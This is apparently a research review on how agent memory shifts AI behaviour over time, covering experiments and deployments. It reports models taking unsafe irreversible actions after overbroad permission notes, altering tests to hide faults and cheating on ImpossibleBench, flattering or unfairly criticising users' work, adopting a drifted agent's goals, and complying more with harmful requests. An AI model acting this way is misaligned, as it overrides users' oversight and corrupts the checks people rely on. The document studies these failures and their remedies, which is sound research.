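*The Memory Trap*, by Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), is the most direct test of how notes affect a model's conduct. The researchers work at Princeton University and at Anthropic, which makes five of the six models they tested. In the first session, a user makes a harmless request and the model writes a note about it. A new session then loads the note automatically and gives the model an unrelated task. The right conduct on that task doesn't depend on the note, so any harmful departure from the no-memory baseline comes from the memory.

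In one set of experiments, the first session was one of 20 small coding chores, such as deleting a to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to ask, using one of six phrasings. The second session was one of 300 simulated tasks with much higher stakes, which a model judge rated at a median of 9 out of 10, compared with 2 for the chores. In 200 of the tasks, the agent could look up a fact that gave it reason to ask the user before acting. In the other 100, no user was available, but an optional check would have revealed a problem. The agent had instructions to be careful with irreversible actions and to check with the user when warranted.

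Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took the unsafe action less than 1% of the time. With a note, Sonnet 4.6 took it 66% to 81% of the time and Opus 4.7 took it 35% to 58% of the time, depending on the type of task. The notes came only from coding tasks, yet they had about as much effect on everyday tasks, such as cancelling a care visit, as on coding tasks.

In one example, a user asked Sonnet 4.6 to delete some benchmark results and added, "Go ahead, no need to check with me." The model then wrote a note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". In a later session, the user asked it to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. The agent questioned the account in all ten runs without memory, but applied the configuration in all ten runs with the note.

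The table gives the percentage of unsafe actions on the 200 tasks where the agent should have asked first. "Transcript" means the agent read the original conversation instead of its own note.

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5 | 33.4 | 80.1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.5 | 17.0 | 53.5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8.2 | 11.4 | 38.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3 | 15.7 | 15.7 |
| Fable 5 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 4.9 |

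The differences between models support Herd's reply that the trained model still matters. Notes raised the failure rate for every model, but by 80 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6 and only four for Fable 5. The high figures don't show how often failures happen in ordinary use, because Liang and colleagues designed the tasks to provoke them.

### Writing too broadly and reading too broadly

Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways a harmless conversation can lead to harm. The model may write a note that covers more situations than the user meant, or it may apply a note to situations the note doesn't cover. They call the situations a note covers its scope.

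Suppose that acting without asking is right in one situation, c₀, and harmful in all others. A full note contains both the action and the situation, while a shortened one contains only "act without asking". An agent that follows its notes exactly does no harm with the full note. With the shortened one, it acts in every situation x, so its rate of harmful actions is

P(x ≠ c₀)

The agent's rate of harm equals the share of later tasks that differ from the original one. If three in ten differ, the agent does harm in 30% of later tasks, even though its note is correct for the situation it came from. Many of the notes on puzzles and shopping had the same flaw, because they left out the conditions under which they were true.

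Liang and colleagues measured how often models write notes that are broader than users' instructions. They had a model rate the instructions and the resulting notes on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect other people. Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than the instruction, by about two levels on average. Only 32 of 575 notes about a request to "prioritize speed here" tied it to the task at hand, and most of the rest turned it into a lasting goal.

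Broad wording explains only part of the harm. Notes at the middle level of the scale or below still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest notes. Only 15% of GPT-5.6's permission notes stated a standing rule, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models, but its notes also made it act unsafely more often. A person who deletes only the sweeping rules from a store would therefore miss many of the dangerous notes.

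Transcripts test overbroad reading more cleanly than notes do, because a transcript has exactly the scope of the original conversation and the model can't have broadened it in writing. Transcripts still raised Sonnet 4.6's rate of unsafe actions from 0.5% to 33.4%. When a task concerned a single item, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely 4 to 20 times as often with notes as with transcripts. But when the agent had to apply a batch of reviewed decisions, one of which was harmful, Sonnet 4.6 applied the harmful one about 83% of the time with either notes or transcripts. Liang and colleagues don't know why batches have this effect. Keeping raw records instead of notes would reduce this kind of drift in most of the models but wouldn't prevent it.

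### Notes that change a model's judgement

Notes can also bias how a model assesses a user's work. In another experiment, users either described a painful event and asked for kindness, or complained that uncritical feedback had harmed them and asked for rigour. Each model wrote ten notes about each kind of user and then reviewed mathematical solutions, arguments and poems that the user claimed to have written.

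With memory of requests for kindness, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem to a better one 55% of the time, up from 21% without memory. This preference rose in all five Claude models, by 26 to 35 percentage points. Sonnet 4.6 also missed the error in 29% of wrong mathematical solutions, up from 22%. The smaller change in mathematics suggests that notes have less influence when the model can check the answer itself.

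Requests for rigour had the opposite effect. Opus 4.7 claimed to find a flaw in about 1% of sound arguments without memory and in 60% with a note. This test used only 40 arguments, and a model judged the replies. But the notes also made all five Claude models grade strong olympiad proofs more harshly, by up to a fifth of a grade on a four-grade scale, and those grades were directly comparable with human ones.

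Here it is less clear that the model applied a preference outside its scope, because a user who asks for strict feedback may well want it on later work too. The model also began to report flaws that didn't exist, which is a clearer failure. In one case, Opus 4.7 without memory praised an argument for rejecting a false choice, but with the note it criticised the same step as a straw man.

These results also show that memory can push a model's judgement in either direction. The same model became too lenient or too harsh depending on what a user had once asked for, and in both cases it moved away from the facts and from how it behaved without memory.

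*Recalling Too Well* tested three existing memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep. On scientific questions, models using them gave in to a user's mistaken beliefs two to four times as often as models that read the chat history. The processed memory did more harm than the original conversation, just as notes did more harm than transcripts.

### From repairing tests to cheating on them

A note about a correct procedure can have a similar effect. Liang and colleagues gave agents small programs with correct code but outdated tests. The right fix was to update the tests, and the agents kept a note on how to do it. Later they faced the reverse, a correct test and faulty code, such as a permission check that gave unknown users administrator rights. The agents couldn't change the code, so they should have left the test failing and reported the problem.

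With a note from ten legitimate repairs, Sonnet 5 hid the fault by altering the test in 82% of episodes, compared with 3% without memory. GPT-5.6's rate rose from 36% to 96%. When Sonnet 5 had transcripts of the ten repairs instead of a note, its rate was below 1%. Sonnet 4.6 was the only Claude model whose rate rose with transcripts, from 11% to 45%.

The same notes increased cheating on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the written requirements. An agent can pass these tests only by cheating, which its instructions forbid. Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% to 74%. Rates rose by 19 percentage points for Opus 4.7, 16 for Sonnet 5 and 4 for Sonnet 4.6, while Fable 5's barely changed, from 18% to 19%.

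In one run, Opus 4.8 read its notes too broadly. It first said that the task was unlike the ones in its notes, and it did the work honestly. After its submission failed, it decided that the notes applied after all and changed the test.

Liang and colleagues conclude that stronger Sonnet and Opus models cheat more when they have memory. The size of the differences depends partly on how runs were counted, because any run that reached 300 messages counted as honest, and memory changed how many runs got that far. With memory, the cheating rate among finished runs rose from 60% to 95% for Opus 4.8, from 88% to 95% for Opus 4.7 and from 22% to 34% for Fable 5. Fable 5 was still the least likely to cheat, but its notes affected it more than the figures for all runs suggest.

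### When a fact about the user works like an instruction

All of these notes came from a request or a procedure, but a memory can change conduct without containing either. In experiments by Dabas and colleagues, stories about a user's impatience or thrift led models to choose worse settings for unrelated professional tools. The stories and the settings shared some words, such as "quick", but this was only part of the cause. When the researchers gave each task the memories written for a different one, so that the words no longer matched, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of the effect and GPT-5.4 kept 41%.

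Dabas and colleagues also examined the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, the long lists of numbers it uses to represent its input. Stories about an impatient user shifted the activations in the same direction as an instruction such as "be impatient". When the researchers pushed the activations back as the model chose a setting, it returned to the correct value in 49 of 66 cases. The model was therefore processing a description of the user partly as if it were an order. This may also explain why some narrowly worded notes were so harmful in *The Memory Trap*, although nobody has made the same measurement on those models.

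Memory software can make the problem worse by removing context. Dabas and colleagues found that three common memory systems often stored a preference from private life as a general instruction. The risk also extends to real tools, not just the ones they invented. An automatic scan of 6,062 real tools flagged 10% as having settings that a user's personality might influence. The researchers searched for harmful memories and found ones that worked for 42 of 50 flagged tools, but for only 3 of 50 others.

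### Does conduct keep getting worse as memory grows?

The main results in *The Memory Trap* and the work on tool settings show one-step effects, in which a model reads a memory and then acts. Even a large one-step effect doesn't show that conduct gets worse as the memory store fills, as it would if drift grew over time.

Liang and colleagues varied the number of earlier test repairs, which provides some evidence on growth. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each model later hid a fault.

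| Model | 1 repair | 5 repairs | 10 repairs | 15 repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0 | 78.5 | 78.0 | 99.3 |
| Sonnet 5 | 54.2 | 80.7 | 82.3 | 79.7 |
| Opus 4.7 | 10.5 | 69.8 | 76.8 | 70.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.2 | 8.0 | 41.2 | 17.8 |
| Fable 5 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 8.0 |

For three of the models, most of the change came within five sessions, and two of them then levelled off. Opus 4.8's rate rose sharply and then fell by more than half. Each figure comes from only six notes, so one unusual note can shift it considerably. Opus 4.8's increase from 29% to 74% on ImpossibleBench also rests on six notes written after ten repairs, when the model hid the most faults.

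Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, followed agents for longer. They had seven models collect experience from harmless tasks and regularly tested whether the models would carry out harmful requests. Compliance rose sharply at first and then stayed high, and no model returned to its starting level. In runs of about 800 steps, safety continued to decline. This is evidence that the agents drifted over time, mostly early on.

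On one set of harmful web requests, GPT-4o's compliance rose from 37% to 51% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 22% when the models were given stored experience from completed tasks. When Zhao and colleagues replaced that experience with extra instructions of the same length, the rates were 38% and 17%, so longer inputs didn't cause the increase. Retrieving more entries at once also made GPT-4o less safe, although each entry was harmless. Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to the records containing many examples of acting and none of refusing.

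Part of the increase may reflect better skills rather than weaker caution. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a simulated household, 39% of these cases arose mainly because the stored experience corrected the format of the agent's commands, which let it finish a harmful task it would previously have failed for technical reasons.

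Failures can also increase over time because the tasks change. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues showed this in *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) with 1,867 emails from the energy company Enron, written in the months before it collapsed. As the emails became more frequent and more sensitive, failures accumulated for an assistant with memory and for one without. Someone looking only at a chart of failures over time could therefore have mistaken the increase for an effect of memory, even for the assistant that had none.

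To remove this problem, they saved copies of the store at different sizes and tested the agent on the same requests with each copy. They counted a failure only if the response with memory was unsafe, the response without memory was safe, and the unsafe content came from the store. Failures increased as the store grew, for office assistants and for agents that use a computer. Changing the order of past tasks made little difference, so the contents of the store mattered more than their order.

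This is the clearest evidence of growth with time, but much of it concerns information rather than values. In one scenario, an assistant at a medical practice answers a diabetic patient's question with details from another patient's file. A larger memory store holds more information that can leak, even if the agent's attitude to privacy never changes. The counting rule also excludes cases where memory made a response safer, so the count doesn't measure the net effect.

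The change can also be sudden. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), an agent's safety held steady as its memory grew, then collapsed at round 60. The researchers suggest that a particular incident in the agent's experience can trigger such a change.

### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

A store may also contain the work of a weaker agent. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models continue such an agent's mistakes. The models managed a simulated investment fund. They were instructed to maximise profit, but received messages urging them to favour the environment. The drift score was 0 when all the money was in the intended shares and 1 when it was all in the others.

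Almost every newer model followed its instructions for 30 steps, while the older GPT-4o-mini did not. When the newer models had to continue from the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally took it further. Reasoning models resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. The models received the record in their input rather than retrieving it from a store, but an agent that retrieves a raw record of another agent's work is in a similar position.

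In another version, the agent had to pursue an environmental goal first and then switch to profit. Most models scored worse when GPT-4o-mini's environmental phase had lasted 32 steps rather than 16. This suggests that drift grows with the length of the record, though the score may exaggerate the growth. The models usually bought the right shares with new money but failed to sell the old ones, and a longer first phase may have left more old shares to sell.

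A model's own past actions can also keep it from following new instructions. Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then told it to pursue the environmental goal instead. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched, as Claude usually did when it reasoned before acting.

Inheritance was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put patients in a prescribed order. Most models there recovered fully from GPT-4o-mini's mistakes. The researchers suspect that the simpler task made the right action easier to identify.

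### What remains after an edit is undone

Changes in conduct might be easy to reverse, since the weights stay the same. Tallam tested this with an agent whose self-description called for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty. Tallam edited the description to call for quick, decisive answers, and the agent then built up memories of users who rewarded speed. Finally, Tallam restored the original description but kept the memories.

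A judge model scored how strongly the answers showed the new, decisive style. The score was 2.0 at the start and 7.0 with the edited description, and it stayed at 7.0 when the memories were added. After Tallam restored the description, it fell only to 5.4. The share of the change that remained was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

Memory added nothing to the score while the edit was in place, but about two thirds of the change remained after the edit was removed. An operator who restores an agent's description but not its memory may wrongly assume that the old behaviour has returned.

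The experiment used only five tasks and one model, and it doesn't show that the edit left a lasting trace. The users in the stored memories had asked for speed, so the same memories might have made an agent decisive even if nobody had edited its description. Tallam didn't test an agent with those memories and an unedited description.

A second experiment used embedding distance to measure how far GPT-4o-mini's and Claude Haiku 4.5's answers moved from their original ones. GPT-4o-mini's answers moved 0.153 with the edit alone, 0.196 with the edit and memory, and 0.149 with memory and the restored description. For Claude, the distances were 0.130, 0.184 and 0.145. The edit again accounted for most of the change, and most of the distance remained after the edit was undone.

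The memory here was a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers that the models hadn't written. Any added text might have changed the models' answers by a similar amount, and Tallam acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish this from a lasting effect of memory. Both experiments examine whether a change persists, but neither shows whether it grows over time.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

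Liang and colleagues propose that agents store each permission with its original scope and ask before using it to justify an irreversible action, but they haven't tested either idea. They tested whether adding harmless information about the user's hobbies would weaken the effect of a permission, and it made little difference for most models. With the longest profile, Sonnet 4.6's rate of unsafe actions fell from 80% to 53% because it wrote fewer standing rules, though the rules it still wrote were as harmful as before.

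Warnings in the prompt only partly help. Dabas and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to judge whether each memory was relevant and ignore those that weren't. This lowered the rate of worse tool settings from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the 0.07 with neutral memories. A separate filter removed every harmful memory in their main test, where the memories were plainly unrelated to the task. In a harder test that mixed relevant and irrelevant memories, the filter kept only 61% of the relevant ones and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones.

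When Zhao and colleagues added examples of refused requests to the store, agents complied with fewer harmful requests but also completed fewer harmless tasks. Al-Tawaha and colleagues instead built a monitor that examines retrieved text before the agent answers. It caught 97% to 98% of the cases that would have led to failures, but that figure doesn't measure how many useful memories it would block.

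Another approach is to test each change to the memory before saving it. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) describes a system whose best versions improved performance by roughly 9% to 12%, and 2.5% to 4.5% of the saved updates later caused unsafe or incorrect behaviour. Each proposed update typically needed 20 to 40 checks. Even at the 2.5% rate, an agent that saves 100 updates has a 92% chance of storing at least one harmful one, if failures are independent.

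## Has drift been seen outside experiments?

Reports from systems in use describe many stored errors, including some that agents kept repeating, but hardly any of these reports isolate the effect of memory. People who use an agent for daily work rarely compare it with the same agent without memory. Over several months, the developer may also release a new model, the operator may rewrite the instructions, and users may bring different tasks. Each of these changes can affect the answers as much as memory does.

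### A false goal in a video game

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on a family of its models, describes one of the clearest cases. An independent developer, Joel Zhang, built a Gemini agent to play Pokémon Blue. The agent kept a list of goals and a log of its actions. Every 100 turns, the system replaced the log with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it compressed the summaries further. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini read the same text and pointed out mistakes.

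At one point in the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants an item called TEA, which doesn't exist in the original. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly concluded that it needed the TEA and spent many hours looking for it or trying to hand it over. The Google team calls it "context poisoning" when false statements about the game spread through the agent's goals and summaries. Such errors could take a very long time to undo, and meanwhile the agent pursued impossible or irrelevant goals.

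The TEA came from what the model had learned in training, so the agent moved away from the facts of the game and toward its prior. The theory of iterated learning predicts this for notes that a system keeps rewriting. The second copy was a weak safeguard because it had the same prior, which the Google team names as one cause of such fixations.

Changing users or tasks can't explain this case, because the game stayed the same. But the model could have made the same mistake without notes, and the Google team reports no run without them, so nobody knows how much the notes prolonged the false goal. In a second run, the team prompted the model to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. It then avoided several mistakes of this kind, though the instruction may also have kept it from using correct knowledge.

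### Agents at work for weeks or months

Brady (2026), in *Springdrift*, describes an agent that worked for a single operator on 19 days of a 23-day period. The system adds records without overwriting old ones, so the operator can trace a decision back to the text the agent had read. The log records 494 pieces of work, 77.5% of them as successes, 19.6% as partial successes and 2.8% as failures. The agent's own software wrote these entries, so the success rate may partly reflect how the model rated its own work.

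The deployment is very weak evidence about drift. Brady gives only totals, which can't show whether the agent improved or declined. Even a comparison of the first 247 entries with the last 247 would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The system also used seven models during the period, and Brady was still adjusting its safety filters. Brady ran no tests with the memory switched off and did not evaluate the system's built-in drift detector.

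One of the five episodes that Brady selected as illustrations is relevant to how errors enter a store. The main agent received text from a subordinate agent as though the operator had typed it. The main agent noticed odd patterns in its conversations and worked out the cause, and Brady replaced the faulty tool. If a system stores such text under the operator's name, a later session could treat a model's guess as a person's instruction.

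Several teams have published anecdotal accounts. In *The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* (July 2026), a two-person Japanese calligraphy business described its dozen or so agents. Each agent read a file of its own notes at the start of every session and updated it at the end. Nine of these files had grown to between 9 and 122 kilobytes. One agent confidently repeated an outdated line from its file three times, and each time someone had to check the original source to correct the error. When the business emptied one agent's file, the notes piled up in another file, which grew to 66 kilobytes and referred to 144 past sessions.

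Another agent's file had turned into a log of its own corrections. The owner found the agent hesitant and defensive, and suspected that rereading the log was the cause. But an agent that makes many mistakes will have a long log of corrections anyway, and being corrected could itself make it cautious. The three wrong answers are better evidence that rereading has an effect, because they repeated a line in the file. The business ran no controlled test of harm, and it stresses that file size measures exposure rather than damage.

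In *Agentics*, the blogger theahura (2026), whose company sells tools for coding agents, reports a comparison that most deployments lack. Over many months, the company tested agents with and without a tool for searching transcripts of past sessions. The transcripts didn't help on software tasks and may have made the agents worse. The agents already had documentation and descriptions of earlier code changes, so the test shows only that transcripts were no use on top of those. In the puzzle experiments, where raw records beat notes, the records held worked solutions that the model couldn't otherwise see. Theahura's post gives no scores, so readers can't judge how large an effect the tests could have missed.

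The company's agents also review each week's work and propose changes to their shared instructions, and staff accept fewer than 20% of the proposals. According to theahura, the rest would have made the agents worse. But nobody tested the agents with the rejected text, so a rejection shows only that a reviewer didn't want the change.

### Does a growing store mean a changing agent?

A store can fill up with useless entries. In *mem0-vigil-recall*, a developer writing as jamebobob (2026) audited all 10,134 entries that a personal agent had stored in 32 days and judged 97.8% of them to be junk. A small model, Gemma 2 2B, extracted the entries for the first 20 days and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the last 12, so the overall figure isn't the junk rate for either model. It also doesn't measure how often the junk affected an answer.

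An agent can write to its memory often and still accumulate little, so counting writes can greatly overestimate how much it could change. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) examines Lita, an AI companion that wrote to its memory 839 times while people used it. Its 253 stored facts all survived, but its observations about users and its account of itself did not build up as designed. The software compared entries by counting shared words, which it separated at spaces. Japanese doesn't put spaces between words, so the software treated each entry as one long word and never found a match. Its confidence in an entry therefore never rose, and every prompt included the eight oldest surviving entries about Lita itself instead of the best-supported ones. The system also discarded 74% of its observations about users.

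ChatGPT creates most of its stored memories without a request from the user. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) counted 7,051 memory updates, of which 4.6% followed a direct command. Most of the content appears faithful. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), an average of 84% of a user's memory entries shared wording with something the user had written. Some entries went slightly further than the user had. For example, a request for "bands like Nirvana" became the memory that the user likes Nirvana.

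That study also found signs that earlier memories may influence later ones. Such influence would be a step toward a feedback loop, but users also repeat themselves, which could produce the same pattern. Both studies examine what ChatGPT stored, not how those memories affected its answers.

### Wikis that a model writes

A more ambitious kind of store became popular in April 2026, after the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described it in *LLM Wiki* (Karpathy, 2026). It has three parts:

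- **Sources:** articles, papers and other documents that the model can read but never change.
- **Wiki:** linked pages that the model writes and revises, such as summaries and pages about people or concepts.
- **Rules:** a file that describes how the model should organise and update the pages.

When the user adds a source, the model reads it and may update 10 to 15 pages. The model answers the user's questions from the pages, and the user can save a good answer as a new page. From time to time, the model checks the wiki for contradictions, outdated claims and pages that no other page links to.

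The fixed sources help protect against drift because a person can check any page against them or have the model rewrite it from scratch. But the model normally answers from its own pages, so an error can persist until somebody returns to the source. The model also rereads its old text while writing each update, which caused much of the damage in the puzzle experiments. Saving answers as pages adds the feedback that made answers converge in simulations of retrieval. Karpathy prefers to add sources one at a time and read the changes, which lets a person catch mistakes early but puts the pages through more rewrites than adding many sources at once.

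Users soon raised the problem of drift. One commenter on Karpathy's text asked how others kept details from disappearing and invented claims from becoming accepted facts over many updates. Another replied with a rule that blocks any update that creates a serious contradiction until a person resolves the conflict, but admitted that two old pages can still contradict each other unnoticed if no check compares them.

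*Karpathy's LLM Wiki Works* (Tuszynski, 2026) gives the most detailed report of long use. Tuszynski had kept a similar wiki for six months and, at several hundred pages, still preferred it to ordinary document retrieval. When something changed, Claude tended to add a dated entry at the top of a page and leave the old description below it. After Tuszynski replaced the software behind a website, a checking program found nine files that still described the old system as current. In another case, two pages used different names for the same financial institution, and a later calculation counted the account there twice.

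These failures mostly left the wiki out of date because Claude didn't make needed updates. Tuszynski doesn't describe pages that became less accurate through repeated rewriting. The count of nine files comes from a search for terms known to be outdated, so it leaves out any errors that nobody thought to look for.

*An LLM wiki changed how I work*, an August 2026 article by the technology journalist Casey Newton, describes a wiki that reached more than 1,440 pages in just over a month. Newton found it very useful for following complicated stories, but opened the original sources before repeating anything from it. The wiki needed almost constant maintenance, partly because pages grew too long and had to be shortened. Newton also disliked Claude's compressed prose and used a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to rewrite much of the system in a newspaper style. That change in style came from the new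 model and instructions, though a later reader might easily attribute it to accumulated notes.

None of these accounts gives the share of a wiki's statements that are wrong. One user with about 7,500 notes reported that an automatic linking program had cut the share of pages without incoming links from about 31% to 19%, but this measures organisation, not accuracy. *Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026) presents a wiki system that logs its own recurring errors, such as unsupported facts and claims that generalise too far from a source. The system uses the log to repair pages and add rules for writing new ones.

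The closest measured error rate comes from *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a different kind of encyclopedia that models wrote entirely from parametric knowledge. In a random sample of claims by GPT-5-mini, evidence supported 68.4% and contradicted 1.2%, and the researchers couldn't verify the other 30.5%. These figures could serve as a baseline for measuring drift, since they describe what a model writes before it has any sources or notes, but they don't measure how those claims change over many updates.

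### The web as a shared store

When chatbots search the web, it serves as a store that many models read, and people are adding more and more model-written text to it. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, based on a sample of 5.1 million pages in many languages and corrected for the errors of AI detectors. The share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before. It is still much lower than Europol's 2022 estimate that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, reported in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

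About half of newly published English articles are mainly AI-generated. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by Paredes and colleagues at Graphite, the company behind *RAG Collapse*, classified 55,400 articles with three detectors. The mainly AI-generated share reached 49.6% in early 2025 and was 49.9% a year later. This plateau is compatible with the faster growth that Visokay and colleagues found, because the share across all pages can keep rising as long as new pages contain more AI text than old ones.

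Estimates of how much web text is AI-written still vary. Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship in over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release, but in only about one in ten .com pages overall in 2026. Visokay and colleagues point out that Pew studied only English pages and did not correct for detector errors.

How much AI text reaches a chatbot's answers depends on what its search tool returns. AI text accounts for 11.6% of pages on the best-connected sites and 27.5% on the least connected. An earlier Graphite study found that people had written 82% of the articles that chatbots cited, according to Particle.news' *Study Finds AI-Written Articles Now Roughly Equal Human Output Online*. *RAG Collapse*, however, tested pages that ChatGPT or Google had cited, and its detector classified about 40% of them as AI-generated. The two studies used different questions, dates and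 detectors, so the difference doesn't establish that chatbots are citing more AI text over time. Detectors also can't tell whether a page repeats an earlier answer from the same chatbot, as it would in a closed loop.

AI-written text in this store may also be less accurate. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) examined 186,000 newspaper articles from the summer of 2025. A detector flagged about 9% of them as partly or fully AI-generated, and these were 8.2 times as likely to contain invented claims as the articles it labelled human-written. Smaller local papers used AI more often, so weaker editing could explain part of the difference.

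Journalists have found chatbots repeating AI-written claims. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* describes tests by the Guardian in which GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia, the AI-generated encyclopedia of Elon Musk's company xAI. According to the Guardian's article, copied in Ammon News' *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk's Grokipedia as source, tests reveal*, ChatGPT repeated claims about the historian Richard Evans that the Guardian had already debunked. It also made stronger claims than Wikipedia does about links between an Iranian telecoms company and the government.

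Grokipedia's claims appeared mainly in answers about obscure topics, where experiments also find that models follow supplied text most readily. The citations make the source of the claims fairly clear, so the cause is better established here than in most cases. But the Guardian tested only selected questions, so its results can't be used to estimate how often this happens. And because a different company's model wrote Grokipedia's text, the tests show a model adopting another model's claims, not drifting on its own writing.

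### Do users' ideas become less varied?

A loop can also pass through people. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that chatbots learn beliefs from their users and repeat them back, and that users then mistake the echo for independent support. In their mathematical model, one AI exchanges beliefs with N − 1 people. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. The group becomes certain of something false if

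(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, this happens once both weights exceed 0.1. The cause is double counting, which also occurs in a store that mixes a model's answers with its evidence.

Qiu and colleagues tested the idea on WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 users and a site that offered ChatGPT's models. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the most active users, new versions had a negative effect on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant.

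Qiu and colleagues call this partial support and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new model version differs from the old one in many ways, so a drop when the version changes doesn't show that training on users' beliefs caused it. The study is also only indirect evidence about memory, because the feedback loop it examines works through retraining and it measures what users wrote, not what the models answered.

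### What a usable measurement would record

A developer could measure drift in a working system without changing what users see. For a random sample of real requests, the system would produce a second, hidden answer with an empty store and everything else unchanged. Both answers would come from the same request on the same day, so a model update or a change in users could not explain a consistent difference between them. A third answer, produced with unrelated text in place of the stored text, would control for input length.

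To find out whether the effect grows, the developer would also run the same version of the model on the same tasks with saved copies of the store, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did with simulated assistants. Reviewers who don't know which answer used memory would then judge whether the answers differ, which one is correct and which one follows the developer's rules. The log would also need to record which entries the model read, who wrote each one and, for those the model wrote, which older notes were in its input at the time.

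Such a test needs about 1,100 independent runs with memory and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 80% to 75% at the usual 5% significance level. Giving both versions the same requests would usually reduce that number. For agents that send emails or change files, the hidden run would also need a simulated copy of the user's accounts, so that the agent doesn't repeat actions in the real ones.
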